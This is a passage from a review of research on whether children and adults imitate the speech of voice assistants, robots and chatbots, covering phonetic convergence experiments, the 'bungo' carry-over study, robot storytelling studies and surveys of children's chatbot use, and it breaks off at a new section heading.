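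But the Glasgow results also suggest why the influence might be weak. Teenagers there could use London features to seem tough among friends who recognised the style. It is less clear what anyone would gain socially by sounding like Siri, and the reaction against "delve" suggests that sounding like a machine can be embarrassing. Many exchanges with assistants are also short, and people may speak loudly and carefully during them. Glasgow teenagers heard "fink" from friends as well as from the television, while people might hear a distinctive feature of a synthetic voice only from the machine.

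Székely and colleagues write in a position paper that it "remains unclear" whether changes made during a conversation with an AI voice carry over into long-term habits. They point out that most researchers have measured alignment within an interaction and have not checked whether people's ordinary speech changed after repeated interactions. They expect some people to adapt and others to actively resist.

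### A study that could settle it

Anderson and colleagues suggest following speakers over time and recording how much they use AI, how much AI-generated language they read or hear, and how their word choice changes. The Glasgow project is a partial model. *Some data on TV and accent change* (Stuart-Smith, 2007) describes tracking two age groups over two years with recordings, questionnaires, interviews and diaries.

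People who talk to machines a lot may differ in other ways from those who don't, so a better study than observation alone would assign the machines at random. Researchers could recruit adults who rarely use voice agents, record each one several times in conversation with a friend as a baseline, and then give them an agent to use daily for six months. Half would get a version that says "sofa" and half a version that says "couch", with a few dozen similar pairs. The researchers could also vary a feature of sound, such as the length of the puff of air after *p*. Székely and colleagues note that modern speech synthesis lets researchers control individual features in this way.

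The important recordings would again be of participants talking to friends, made once a month. The people analysing them would not know which version each participant had. If the agent's influence accumulates, the gap between the two groups should widen each month. The researchers could also record participants after they returned the agent, to test whether any change in their speech lasts, and record people who live with them but never use the agent, to test whether it spreads.

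A third group would read the same replies on a screen and type their answers, which would separate the effects of talking and reading. Participants in all the groups would also encounter ordinary chatbots, so the researchers would need to choose words that those chatbots do not already use unusually often. They should also ask how attached participants feel to the agent, since engagement mattered in the Glasgow study.

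The study would have to be large. Yakura and colleagues calculated that they needed 352 people for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations. Detecting an effect half that size would take roughly four times as many people, about 1,400, and the effect on pronunciation in a chat with a friend could well be even smaller.

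## Do children take on the sound of a machine's voice?

Nearly all the evidence comes from adults. The few studies of children suggest that they too make their speech more like a machine's while talking to it, most clearly in loudness and timing. But most of these studies are small, and children also speak to machines in a special way that can be mistaken for alignment.

### Do children imitate people more than adults do?

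When a family moves to another region, the children usually pick up the local accent faster and more thoroughly than their parents. If this is because children are better imitators, a machine's voice should also affect them more than it affects adults. Two research teams have compared how much children and adults imitate recorded human voices, and their results differ.

Nielsen (2014), in *Developmental Changes in Phonological Representation*, again studied the puff of air after consonants like *p*, which she had lengthened in her earlier experiment with adults. She tested 16 preschoolers aged four or five, 15 third graders aged eight or nine, and 18 college students. They named pictures of things like a pizza and a cake, listened to a woman saying twelve of the words that began with *p*, and then named the pictures again. Nielsen had lengthened the woman's puffs to about 108 milliseconds.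 The preschoolers' puffs averaged 62 milliseconds at first and grew by about 15, compared with about 12 for the third graders and about 7 for the adults. All three groups also lengthened the puff in words beginning with *k*, which the woman had not said.

Goldinger's theory of memory traces can explain why the children changed more than the adults. A four-year-old has heard "pizza" far fewer times than a student, so each new hearing should count for more. By the same reasoning, the preschoolers should have changed more than the third graders, but the difference between those two groups was too small to be reliable. Nielsen mentions a simpler possibility. The woman spoke in the lively style adults use with small children, which may have appealed more to the children than to the students.

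Paquette-Smith, Schertz and Johnson, in *Comparing phonetic convergence in children and adults*, used a very similar procedure with 48 Canadian children aged five and six and 60 adults. Each participant heard one of three women, who had Canadian, Australian and Mandarin accents. Neither the children nor the adults lengthened their puffs afterwards. The children in the Canadian condition had started with puffs averaging about 80 milliseconds in *p* words, compared with about 60 for the children in Nielsen's study, so they may have been speaking unusually carefully and had less room to lengthen their puffs.

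The researchers then ran a shadowing task with 48 new children and 48 new adults, and had everyone name the pictures once for practice before recording the baseline. This time participants imitated, lengthening their puffs by about 12 milliseconds on average, and children did so about as much as adults.

This second experiment does not firmly contradict Nielsen's. The children lengthened their puffs about one millisecond more than the adults, but the margin of error was more than five milliseconds in either direction, so a difference nearly as large as Nielsen found is still possible. It is safer to say that any age difference is small and depends on the task.

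The effect of age may also depend on the feature of speech. Nielsen lists earlier studies in which five-year-olds copied intonation more than three-year-olds did, but younger children matched the length of words more closely than older children and adults did. In other studies, age made no difference. These findings don't provide a general rule for predicting how strongly a child will respond to a machine.

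In Paquette-Smith and colleagues' shadowing task, children and adults both imitated the Mandarin-accented woman more than the Canadian one. The researchers had expected children to imitate the local accent most, because five-year-olds tend to prefer people who sound like those around them. The children could tell the accents apart, since in the first experiment they correctly picked the Canadian as the one who talked most like them in more than three-quarters of trials. Because there was only one speaker for each accent, the result may be due to something else about these women's voices. Still, an unfamiliar voice did not put the children off imitating, which matters for machines that sound slightly odd.

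If children are not much better than adults at imitating speech in the laboratory, they may pick up accents so well because they have stronger social reasons to do so. Paquette-Smith and colleagues cite a study in which nine-year-olds who were well integrated in their class shifted their speech further towards their classmates' than more isolated children did. A voice assistant can give a child plenty of speech to imitate, but it doesn't offer a group of friends to join.

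### Loud and quiet characters

The earliest of these studies with machines is also one of the most convincing. In the early 2000s, Sharon Oviatt, Courtney Darves and Rachel Coulston had children aged 7 to 10 learn about marine biology by asking animated sea creatures questions. The creatures answered in synthetic voices that sounded either extroverted and loud or introverted and soft.

*Amplitude convergence in children's conversational speech with animated personas* (Coulston, Oviatt and Darves, 2002) measured how loudly the children spoke. The energy of their speech differed by 29% on average between the loud and the soft characters, and 77% of the children adjusted towards the character's voice, when about half would have done so if their loudness had drifted at random. *Adaptation of users' spoken dialogue patterns in a conversational interface* (Darves and Oviatt, 2002) measured how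 long 24 children waited before speaking. Their delays moved 18.4% towards the character's. By 2004 the researchers had also examined other features of timing, and found that the children adapted most in their loudness and pauses.

The design rules out several explanations that are hard to exclude in other studies. The children were not simply using one loud voice for machines, because both kinds of character were machines and the children spoke more loudly to one kind than the other. Growing confidence could explain why they got louder, but not why they got quieter when they moved from a loud character to a soft one. Since they changed in both directions, they must have been responding to something about the characters.

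It is less clear what the children were responding to. The extroverted and introverted voices differed in their whole manner, so a child may have picked up the mood of a boisterous character and become boisterous too, as some of the students may have done with the enthusiastic Alexa. The change in loudness was also modest. If the 29% refers to acoustic energy in the strict physical sense, it amounts to about one decibel, close to the smallest difference people can hear.

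### Spot the difference with a robot

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2023), a group at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, studied longer conversations in *Phonetic entrainment in L2 human-robot interaction*. In the study, 14 autistic children and 12 typically developing children of similar age played a game with Furhat, the robot bust with a projected face. The children spoke Cantonese at home and played in English, their second language (L2). The child and the robot each had a version of the same farm scene and had to find five differences by talking. They did this with four pairs of scenes, for 10 to 15 minutes each.

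The researchers chose a robot because its voice stays the same, whereas a human partner may adjust to an autistic child's speech. They recorded the children playing the game, and naming the same pictures before and after it. They measured vowel formants, average pitch and pitch range (the distance between a speaker's highest and lowest pitch).

During the game, the children's vowels moved closer to the robot's, mainly in the second formant, which depends on how far forward the tongue is. The autistic children came closest in the second half of the game. The typically developing children came closest in the first half, although their change from the starting point was not statistically significant when tested alone. Hong and colleagues also report that both groups moved towards the robot in average pitch, but only the typically developing children did so in pitch range. When the children named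 the pictures afterwards, their vowels and average pitch were about as far from the robot's as at the start.

Hong and colleagues take this return as a sign that the children had been responding to the robot and had not merely improved with practice. But the task changed too. The children named pictures one at a time before and after the game and held a conversation during it, and people's pitch and vowels usually change when they stop reciting words and start talking. The children's speech might have followed the same pattern with a robot that sounded quite different. A second group playing with another voice would have shown whether it did.

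The children were also learning English, which makes any shift in their speech harder to interpret. The robot spoke American English with clear, consistent vowels, and it listened for certain words before giving its next answer. A child whose pronunciation moved closer to the robot's may have been trying to speak better English or to make sure the robot understood.

The results also don't rule out that autistic children can align in pitch range. As a group, their range was similar to the robot's before the game started, so they had less room to move closer, and the distance score works poorly in such cases. Individual children also varied a lot. Between the first and second halves of the game, 5 of the 14 autistic children moved closer to the robot's range, compared with 7 of the 12 other children.

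A larger study, *Individual Variation in Phonetic Accommodation of Mandarin-Speaking Children* (2024), avoids the second-language problem because its 55 children played a similar game in Mandarin, with a virtual version of Furhat. The researchers compared words the children said before the game with the same words said afterwards, so the task was the same both times. The children's pitch, vowel length and vowel formants moved closer to the robot's. Children differed widely in how much they changed, and their personalities predicted these differences better than their opinion of the robot did.

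This result is stronger than the earlier one because the change lasted after the game ended. But practice could account for some of it. People tend to say words faster the second time, and children generally speak more slowly than adults, so repeating the list could by itself have brought the children's vowels closer in length to an adult-sounding robot's. Researchers could measure the effect of practice by having other children name the pictures twice with a silent game in between.

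*Phonetic accommodation of Mandarin-speaking children in human-human interaction and human-robot interaction* (Hong, 2024), a doctoral thesis, adds a comparison with human partners. In one study children played spot the difference with another child, and in the other with a robot. The next table shows whether the children's pronunciation had moved towards or away from their partner's after the game. The first formant depends mainly on tongue height. The vowel space is the area that a speaker's vowels cover, and it is larger when the vowels are more distinct.

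| Feature | After playing with a child | After playing with a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Towards | Towards |
| Vowel length | Towards | Towards |
| First formant | Towards | Away |
| Vowel space | Away | Towards |

Pitch and vowel length changed in the same way with the robot and with other children, which could mean that children carry over some habits from talking to people. Practice could also explain this, since the children repeated the word list in both studies. The vowels otherwise followed no common pattern. During the game, the children's pitch moved towards the robot's but away from other children's. These results give no reason to think that children align less with a robot than with each other, but they don't show that children treat the two alike.

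### Ten families and an alien

In most of these experiments, a child talked to a machine alone, but Mehlman and colleagues studied groups. Their scripted alien talked with 30 groups of young adults, mostly students, and with 10 families with children aged 8 to 14. It asked them about their days at university or school and gave obvious hints that it had sinister plans for the Earth.

The researchers measured pitch and loudness directly and used software to estimate how excited, positive and dominant each voice sounded. They also ran the recordings through two speech models, Whisper and Mimi. Whisper, OpenAI's speech-to-text model, converts sound into long lists of numbers before producing text. The researchers treated two people's speech as similar if their lists were close together. They expected Whisper's numbers to reflect mainly the meaning of the speech, and Mimi's to reflect mainly its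 sound.

| Who talked with whom | From turn to turn | Between the first and last five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with each other | Closer on nearly every measure | Closer in average pitch and slightly in Mimi's numbers, further apart in emotion |
| Family members with each other | Closer in excitement, dominance and both models' numbers | No reliable change |
| Adults with the alien | No reliable alignment | No clear change |
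| Children with the alien | No reliable alignment | Closer in Whisper's numbers, further apart in loudness |

The adults were mostly strangers, and Mehlman and colleagues suggest that they matched each other's speech to get along. In a survey afterwards, 70% agreed that their group had a good rapport. Within families, the researchers found no reliable matching of pitch or loudness, and suggest that children may attend more to emotion than to such fine details. The evidence for that is thin, because the match in pitch between children and their parents only narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.0505). With 30 families instead of 10, it might well have passed.

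Nobody aligned reliably with the alien from turn to turn. One possible reason is that people felt no need to build rapport with a cartoon. Another is that the alien asked the questions and the humans answered them, and questions and answers differ in melody and style whoever is speaking. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to replace the alien with a human interviewer for some of the groups.

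Over the whole session, the children's speech grew closer to the alien's on the Whisper measure, but the speech of their parents and the adult groups did not. Mehlman and colleagues suggest that the children may have been more absorbed in the story and formed a stronger bond with the alien. The difference between children and adults would be important if it held up, because it is the only sign in the study that children respond to a machine more than adults do.

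There are several reasons to doubt that the children took on the sound of the alien's voice. No single number in Whisper's lists stands for pitch, word choice or anything else a listener could recognise, and the lists probably mix several properties of speech, so nobody can say what changed. If the lists mainly reflect meaning, as the researchers intended, the children came to resemble the alien in what they said, not in how they sounded. Mimi's numbers, which should capture sound better, showed no reliable change.

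The alien's script is another possible cause. Its last questions differed from its first ones and may have prompted longer or more story-like answers. The parents heard the same questions and didn't show the same change, which counts against this explanation. However, they may have left more of the talking to their children.

The sample was also very small, with only ten families. No family session had more than three human speakers, so there can't have been many more than twenty children, and one or two who were especially engaged in the story could have moved the average. The statistical evidence was modest too, with p-values of about 0.03. The researchers corrected for multiple tests within each type of measure, but they examined several types, at two timescales, for several combinations of speakers. With so many comparisons, a few results of this strength are likely to occur by chance.

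The change in loudness is easier to understand. The alien's loudness stayed the same, while the children grew louder and sounded more dominant as the session went on. Their voices probably moved away from the alien's because they were gaining confidence. If the alien had been much louder than the children, the same growth in confidence would have looked like alignment. The earlier study of loud and soft characters is better evidence about loudness because the researchers changed the machine's voice and watched whether the children followed.

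### Why a higher pitch isn't alignment

Children often raise their pitch when they talk to a machine. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Barreda and colleagues, 2024) compared 49 Californian children aged 7 to 12 with 68 adults, most of them students. Over Zoom, each participant talked once with a young woman and once with an Amazon Echo in the same room as her. The woman and the Echo each asked for words from a list, and the participant answered with sentences like "The word is pig". Both then repeated what they had heard and asked for the sentence again. In 4 of 24 cases they responded as if unsure, for example by asking whether the word was "pick" or "pig".

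Children and adults both spoke slightly more slowly and at a slightly higher pitch to the Echo than to the woman. By the published coefficients, the children's pitch was about a quarter of a semitone higher with the Echo, whereas the adults' pitch hardly differed. Adults slowed down more, taking roughly 13% longer to say their sentences to the Echo, compared with about 8% for the children.

When children raise their pitch for Alexa, they usually move further from its voice, because their own pitch is usually already higher than that of its female voice. Suppose a nine-year-old speaks at 260 hertz and the assistant at 200. She would have to lower her pitch to align with it. If she raises it to 264 hertz instead, the gap grows from 60 hertz to 64.

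The timing of the change supports the same conclusion. Children raised their pitch most when the Echo had misunderstood them, and lowered it again when the Echo had heard them correctly. The Echo's voice was the same in both cases, so they could not have been imitating it. They also raised their pitch after the woman's mistakes, but by less. Cohn and colleagues conclude that children do this to be understood. Children have good reason to, since in a study the researchers cite, a voice assistant responded correctly to only half of the requests made by children aged 5 to 10.

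Children were also no more likely than adults to say that Alexa seemed like a person. About half of each group said it did, at least somewhat, and they raised their pitch and slowed down about as much as those who said it didn't. This doesn't fit the common idea that children talk to machines differently because they mistake them for people.

The pitch result from Hong and colleagues' robot game may need another look in this light. The robot had an adult man's voice, which must have been well below the pitch of most of the children. The researchers rescaled everyone's pitch before comparing it, and the direction of their published coefficients suggests that the children's pitch rose during the game. If so, the children's actual pitch moved away from the robot's and came closer only on the rescaled measure. A reviewer of the paper suggested that the children wanted the robot to understand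 them better, which would explain a rise.

Younger children may behave differently. Cohn and colleagues describe an experiment where German-speaking children aged 5 and 6 raised their pitch and loudness more for an apparent human than for a voice assistant, the opposite of what the older Californians did. This is probably Gampe and colleagues' 2023 study of an assistant named Sila, whose title says that the way children speak with her depends on what they think about her. Perhaps the younger children had less experience of being misheard, or were livelier with a partner they took for a person. The experiment compared how the children spoke to each partner, so it does not show whether their voices became more like the assistant's.

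To measure children's alignment in pitch, researchers therefore need at least two machine voices, one high and one low, that make the same mistakes. Children who align should speak at a higher pitch to the high voice than to the low one, even if they raise their pitch for both.

### Toddlers, homes and voice chatbots

Most children in these experiments with machines were of school age, and the youngest were five. By that age, children can produce most of the sounds of their language. Toddlers are still learning the boundaries between speech sounds, so a synthetic voice might affect them more or differently. Imitation starts early. Nielsen cites a study in which babies of 12 to 20 weeks heard recorded vowels, and the older ones produced vowels closer to those they had heard.

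*Robot speech* (Hanulíková, Tolksdorf and Kapp, 2026), an overview of how robots talk to children, describes an experiment in which five-year-olds' brain activity followed a robot's speech as well as an adult's, though with a longer delay for the robot. This is evidence that children process synthetic speech in a broadly similar way to human speech, but it doesn't show whether they go on to speak like the robot.

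The setting also matters. These children talked to machines in laboratories or on supervised video calls, usually with an adult nearby and a task to finish. At home, a child may shout a request across the kitchen, argue with a brother about the next song, or chat to a toy in bed. The first two situations probably encourage loud, clear speech, while the third gives the child more opportunity to align with the machine.

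None of these experiments followed children's voices over weeks or months of use. Repeated use could strengthen alignment if children become attached to a machine, as the Glasgow teenagers were to *EastEnders*. Cohn and colleagues mention a long-term study of conversation logs in which children aged 5 to 7 kept treating voice assistants as people and showed emotional attachment to them. But children might also lose interest or settle into short commands.

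The machines have changed since most of this research. The sea creatures had synthetic voices from 2002, and Cohn and colleagues' Echo played prepared lines. A child can now hold an open-ended conversation with a voice chatbot, and Hanulíková and colleagues note that developers are connecting similar language models to robots. If such machines understood children well, alignment would be easier to see, because children would have less reason to raise their pitch. But Hanulíková and colleagues report that speech recognition still has difficulty with children's speech, and that robots' speech is still fairly uniform and hardly adjusts to the individual child.

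Children's voices change as they grow, which would complicate a long-term study in a way that does not arise with adults. If a boy of 12 talks every day to an assistant with a man's voice, his pitch will probably be closer to it a year later, because his voice is breaking. A five-year-old's speech will become faster and more adult-like whether or not she owns a talking toy. If a study only compared recordings from before and after, both children would seem to have imitated the machine strongly. Assigning the machines' voices at random, as in the study outlined for adults, would solve this, because the children in both groups would be growing up at the same rate.

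## Do children pick up a machine's phrases and use them with people?

Children readily learn words and phrases from machines. In one experiment, most children later used a machine's word with a parent, but few used it with a stranger. Carry-over is when someone picks up a way of speaking from a machine and then uses it with people. The evidence for it in children comes from small studies, and in the study with the clearest evidence, the machine was set up to teach the children the word.

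Much of what adults teach children to say consists of linguistic routines, which are fixed phrases like "please", "excuse me" and "thank you" for situations that keep coming up. A child who learned a routine from a machine would have plenty of chances to use it with people.

### "Bungo"

Hiniker, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?*, tested this with a routine they made up. They had 22 children aged 5 to 10 chat with a cartoon character on a tablet, while a researcher in another room controlled what it said. All the children had used an assistant such as Siri or Alexa before. Early on, the character explained that it sometimes began to speak very slowly, and that the child could say "bungo" to remind it to speed up. After a few minutes of friendly talk, it slowed to less than a quarter of its usual speed. Fourteen children said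 "bungo" straight away. The other eight needed one to three reminders, but all eventually used the word on their own.

From then on, nobody mentioned the word. Each child met a second character, which had a different voice and also slowed down. Then the researcher left the room for five minutes, and the parent, who knew about the plan, slowed down too. When the researcher came back to interview the child, she asked three of her questions very slowly. Parents also slowed down their speech once more at home, usually within a day, and reported what happened by email.

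| Who slowed down | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| Second character | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| Parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| Researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| Parent, at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |

Children said "bungo" to the characters in a matter-of-fact way, but 11 of the 13 who used it with their parents did so playfully. One girl beamed at her mother, told her, "You're not a robot, mama!", and then tried "Bungo?" to see if it would work. A boy began to talk slowly himself, and when his mother said "bungo", he thanked her for the reminder, just as the character had done. Several parents said the word had become a private joke. Two children were annoyed, and one of them looked into the camera and asked whether someone could help her mother.

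Most children waited for the researcher to finish her slow questions. Some smirked or glanced at their parent, so they had probably noticed how slowly she was speaking. Hiniker and colleagues suggest that children feel free to try out something odd on a parent but fall back on ordinary manners with a stranger. The difference between parent and researcher is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few children. But the researcher always came last, and children may have found it harder to interrupt her interview questions than a chat with their parent.

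The experiment shows that a child can learn a routine from a machine, recognise a situation in which it might work on a person, and try it without prompting. It is weaker evidence that the machine changed how children talk to their parents. Parents don't normally start speaking very slowly in the middle of a sentence, so the children were using the machine's word on a parent who had just begun to act like the machine. Many of the children treated it as a game, and they may have gone on asking their parents to hurry up in the usual way.

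The character also told the children what the word was for, and rewarded them by speeding up whenever they said it. An assistant that praised children for saying "please" would be teaching in a similar way. But no assistant teaches children its apologetic tone, its deference or any wording that makes it seem feminine. Children would have to pick these up from hearing them, and Hiniker and colleagues did not test whether they do. The boy who thanked his mother was doing an impression, although he had picked up the line without being taught it.

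### Words nobody taught

*Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling* (Kory Westlund, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) provides better evidence on untaught words. A furry robot called Tega told a picture-book story about a lost frog to 45 children, aged five on average. An experimenter had a toucan puppet fall asleep before the story and wake up afterwards, upset at having missed it. The children then told the puppet the story with the pictures in front of them. Four to six weeks later, the researchers asked 34 of them to tell it again.

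The robot's story came in two versions that differed in six words. For example, one group of children heard "crag" and "hill" where the other heard "rock" and "cliff". Children who heard the first version used an average of 1.75 of its words and 1.00 of the other version's. Those who heard the second used 2.00 of its words and 0.70 of the other's. Both groups described the same pictures, so the robot's choice of words probably explains the difference. This is lexical alignment if the child knew both words. The children mostly reused easy words. Each version contained three harder ones, such as "crag" and "antlers", and children used fewer than one of them on average.

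Kory Westlund and colleagues also tested whether the robot's manner of speaking mattered. An actress recorded the story twice, once expressively and once in a flat voice that imitated the synthetic speech of the time. To measure how closely children followed the robot's phrasing, the researchers removed words like "the", reduced the remaining words to their basic forms, and counted the three-word sequences that appeared in both the robot's story and the child's. For example, if the robot and the child both said that the boy and the dog woke up, the shared sequence "boy dog wake" counted as one match.

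| Measure | Expressive voice | Flat voice |
|---|---|---|
| Matching phrases, straight afterwards | 6.67 | 4.47 |
| Matching phrases, 4 to 6 weeks later | 4.20 | 2.42 |
| Length of child's story, straight afterwards | 192 words | 211 words |
| Length of child's story, 4 to 6 weeks later | 169 words | 125 words |

Children reused about 50% more of the robot's phrases when it had spoken expressively. The gap was proportionally larger weeks later, but part of it arose because the children who had heard the expressive voice now told longer stories, which gave them more chances to repeat the robot's phrases. Story length cannot explain the first gap, because these children's stories were slightly shorter than the other children's at that point.

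The totals overstate how much children copied. Any child who sees a picture of a boy and a dog waking up is likely to say so, and no group told the story without hearing the robot first. The comparison between the two voices avoids this problem, but both differences only just reached statistical significance. The first came almost entirely from native speakers of English, who averaged 10.2 matching phrases after the expressive voice and 4.4 after the flat one. Children still learning English averaged 4.6 and 4.2. Only six native speakers had heard the expressive voice, so one or two very good storytellers could have produced much of the gap.

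Several weeks is far longer than the three-minute break after which Yakura and colleagues tested adults. But these children were retelling the same story from the same pictures, and a child may remember whole lines of a story without using them in everyday conversation.

Current voice chatbots sound much more like the expressive recording than the flat one. If the result holds up, children may reuse more of a chatbot's phrases than older experiments with monotonous voices suggest.

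### A robot that adapts to the child

In a later experiment with Tega, the robot aligned with the children. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal (2019), in *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory*, worked with 86 children aged 3 to 8. For some, software moved the robot's pitch and speed towards the child's, and an operator made the robot louder and livelier for outgoing children and quieter for shy ones. Some children learned that the robot had trouble hearing. As in the earlier experiment, the robot told the frog story, and 67 children retold it, this time to the robot.

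Children smiled and laughed more when the robot adapted to them. If children align with partners they like, they should also have borrowed more of the adaptive robot's language. They did use more of the story's harder words, but only if they had also learned that the robot had poor hearing. They may have kept to the robot's words to help it understand them, but learning about its poor hearing made no such difference when the robot did not adapt. Only 15 of the children who retold the story had experienced both features, so the combination needs testing again.

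According to the paper's abstract, these children also matched more of the robot's phrases, but the detailed results show no reliable difference between the groups in phrase matching. Across all groups, children who felt closer to the robot repeated slightly more of its phrases, but the link was weak, and either could have led to the other. Children who enjoyed the story may also have remembered it better and liked the robot more for telling it.

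### Two months at preschool, eight days at home

In *A Long-Term Study of Young Children's Rapport, Social Emulation, and Language Learning* (Kory-Westlund and Breazeal, 2019), seventeen preschoolers swapped stories with a robot in eight sessions over about two months. The robot only asked them to tell a story, but several borrowed its characters and plots. One child made up new adventures for Micah, a boy from one of the robot's stories.

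The children also picked up some of the robot's set phrases, including "See you later, alligator!" They seemed to use these more in later sessions, although the increase could easily be due to chance. The robot had not explained this farewell or rewarded anyone for using it. It is an everyday phrase that a child could also use at home, but the researchers recorded only the sessions with the robot, so they could not tell whether any child said it to a parent or teacher.

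Children who seemed to have a better rapport with the robot repeated more of its phrases. However, the researchers measured rapport by how closely a child's use of small grammatical words matched the robot's. A child who picks up a lot of the robot's language will tend to score highly on both measures, whether or not she likes the robot.

*ELLA* (Antony, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes parents' reports of everyday life at home. The study left a robot that runs on a language model with ten children aged 4 to 6 for eight days. Parents chose four words for their child, such as "clumsy" or "gumption". The robot told new stories about the child's favourite subjects, using the chosen word about seven times in each, and then asked questions. At the end, children could pick out the right picture for an average of 2.6 more of their four words than at the start.

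Children used some of the words away from the robot. One five-year-old said he was "frisky" when he was excited about building a toy, and "clumsy" when it fell apart in his hands. Another child was reading with a parent about a girl who kept trying. When the parent asked what that was called, the child answered, "Perseverance...and gumption!" Words like "sheriff" were less likely to come up again because families seldom had a reason to say them.

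These children used a machine's words with people when the words were useful, which the "bungo" experiment could not show. But they were mostly learning new words rather than choosing the robot's word over one they already used. Their parents had picked the words, knew to listen for them and sometimes prompted the children to say them. Without a comparison group, we can't tell how many words the children would have learned if their parents had read them similar stories.

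Parents also noticed that children slowed down, spoke up and pronounced words more clearly when talking to the robot, which is device-directed speech. Antony and colleagues had told families that full sentences would help the robot, and children's replies were about one word longer in the second half of the study than in the first. It might be welcome if children also gave fuller replies to people, but they might pick up poor turn-taking too, since the robot sometimes interrupted them or answered too late. The researchers measured reply length only in conversations with the robot, and they did not test whether children's turn-taking with people changed.

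### Learning from a machine and from a person

A machine can apparently teach children a few words about as well as a person can. In *Mathemyths*, Zhang, Jeon and colleagues (2024) had 35 children aged 4 to 8 make up stories with either a GPT-4 voice agent or a researcher. Both partners worked mathematical terms into the story and explained them. The two groups learned a similar amount, and the children who had talked to the agent could use the terms in new contexts. With so few children, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the groups.

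The children gave the agent fewer substantial answers than they gave the researcher, and 9.9% of their responses to it were along the lines of "I don't know", compared with 1.8% with the researcher. The agent's questions partly explain this. For example, it asked how characters might use a cloud to speed up a journey, while the researcher asked how they could get through a traffic circle faster. Younger children answered both partners about equally often and at similar length. It was mainly the older children who said more to the researcher.

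Two studies compared voice agents with people in helping children understand stories. Hurtado's undergraduate thesis, *How Children Learn with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), describes a 2021 experiment by Ying Xu and colleagues in which an adult or a voice agent asked children questions during a story. The questions improved children's understanding by about half a standard deviation with either partner, but children gave the adult more varied and relevant answers. In Hurtado's own experiment, 60 children aged 7 to 13 talked about as much with a voice agent as with a person, but she concluded that the agent was not yet as good at helping them understand the story. A synthetic voice can't explain the difference, because her agent used recordings of a human experimenter.

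If children say less to a machine, they also get less practice in using its phrases, which could limit how many they keep. The comparisons may also overstate how well machines do relative to people. In Zhang's experiment, the human partner was a researcher following a strict procedure, whereas a parent can connect a new word with something that happened yesterday and bring it up again tomorrow. Hanulíková and colleagues report mixed results from robots even for the limited task of teaching a language. Some studies found gains in pronunciation and vocabulary, while others found improvement only in listening.

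### Why children might be more open than adults, or less

A four-year-old has heard and said each word far fewer times than an adult, so a machine's phrasing, like its pronunciation, competes with less earlier experience. Hanulíková and colleagues add that children are especially sensitive to vocal cues to a speaker's trustworthiness and competence, and have a limited understanding of what an artificial speaker is. Children may therefore be more willing than adults to treat a machine's way of talking as a model for their own.

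One reason for caution is research by Patricia Kuhl, cited by Kory Westlund and colleagues, in which infants learned to distinguish new speech sounds when a live person spoke them, but not when they came from video or audio recordings. This fits the idea that to learn language well, young children need a partner who responds to them. Chatbots do respond, so the result is stronger evidence against learning from television than against learning from chatbots. A chatbot that often mishears a child or answers too late may fall somewhere between television and one that responds well.

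Children also learn early to speak differently to different people. Hiniker and colleagues describe research in which two-year-olds changed how they made themselves understood depending on whether they were talking to a parent or an unfamiliar adult. Very young bilingual children switch languages to suit the listener. Children who can do this can probably also reserve a few phrases for Alexa. They also seem to put machines in a separate category. Kory-Westlund and Breazeal asked the children who had talked to the robot Tega to arrange pictures on a line from a woman to a table. The children placed Tega near a cat and a frog, and further from the woman than they placed a baby.

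Both arguments could be right, because they concern different steps. A child's inexperience with language makes her more likely to learn a phrase, and her sense that machines are different affects whom she says it to. This fits the "bungo" results, in which every child learned the word but few tried it with a stranger. It also suggests that children should readily use a generally useful word like "clumsy" with people, but should use a phrase that sounds like a machine only with the machine or as a joke.

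Younger children may be worse at keeping the two apart, but Hiniker and colleagues studied only 22 children, too few to show how this changes between the ages of 5 and 10. There is even less evidence about toddlers, who are still learning their first routines. The youngest participants in the Tega experiments were three children aged three, and the researchers left them out of the story analysis because one didn't retell the story and the other two said very little.

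## What gendered and subservient language do children hear from conversational agents?

People often worry that children hear voice assistants obey every order, apologise, and thank people for insults, all in a woman's voice. Testers found replies like these in 2017 and 2018, but companies had rewritten many of them by 2020. Children now also talk to chatbots and toys that run on language models, where flattery may be a bigger problem than servility.

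### How many children talk to machines?

Many American children use a voice assistant before they start school. Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids* uses a May 2025 survey of 3,054 parents, and the center's *11% of parents say their child uses a smartwatch* breaks down their answers by the child's age.

| Child's age | Uses a voice assistant | Uses an AI chatbot |
|---|---|---|
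| Under 2 | 12% | Not reported |
| 2 to 4 | 27% | Not reported |
| 5 to 7 | 36% | 3% |
| 8 to 10 | 46% | 7% |
| 11 to 12 | 53% | 15% |

A one-year-old who "uses" an assistant may be babbling at her parents' speaker. The chatbot figures are probably too low for today. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 58% of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot, based on a March 2026 survey in which 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 answered for themselves. Use may have grown in the ten months between the surveys, but parents also miss some of what their children do. In another Pew survey, described in *Survey shows parents underestimate their teenagers’ use of AI chatbots*, 64% of American teenagers said they used chatbots, but only 51% of parents said their teenager did.

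Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, surveyed 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 in August and September 2026. According to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), 81% of those who go online had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* gives the same percentage for ages 11 to 17 only, so the figure for younger children is uncertain. Among the chatbot users, 35% used one daily, and 9% had used one for company or as someone to talk to.

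Talking toys reach younger children. Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026) reports a survey of 1,004 American parents of children up to age 8. In early December 2025, 15% had bought an AI toy and another 10% definitely planned to. A British poll in The Independent's *Half of UK children own AI toys despite parental safety fears* (2026) found a much higher figure, but its question covered any "AI-enabled toy or device", which could include things that don't hold a conversation.

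These figures count users, not how long they talk, and the chatbot figures don't separate speaking from typing. Schoolwork was a common reason for using a chatbot in the Ofcom survey. A girl who types her homework questions reads the chatbot's wording but doesn't hear a voice.

### Voice, name, wording and commands

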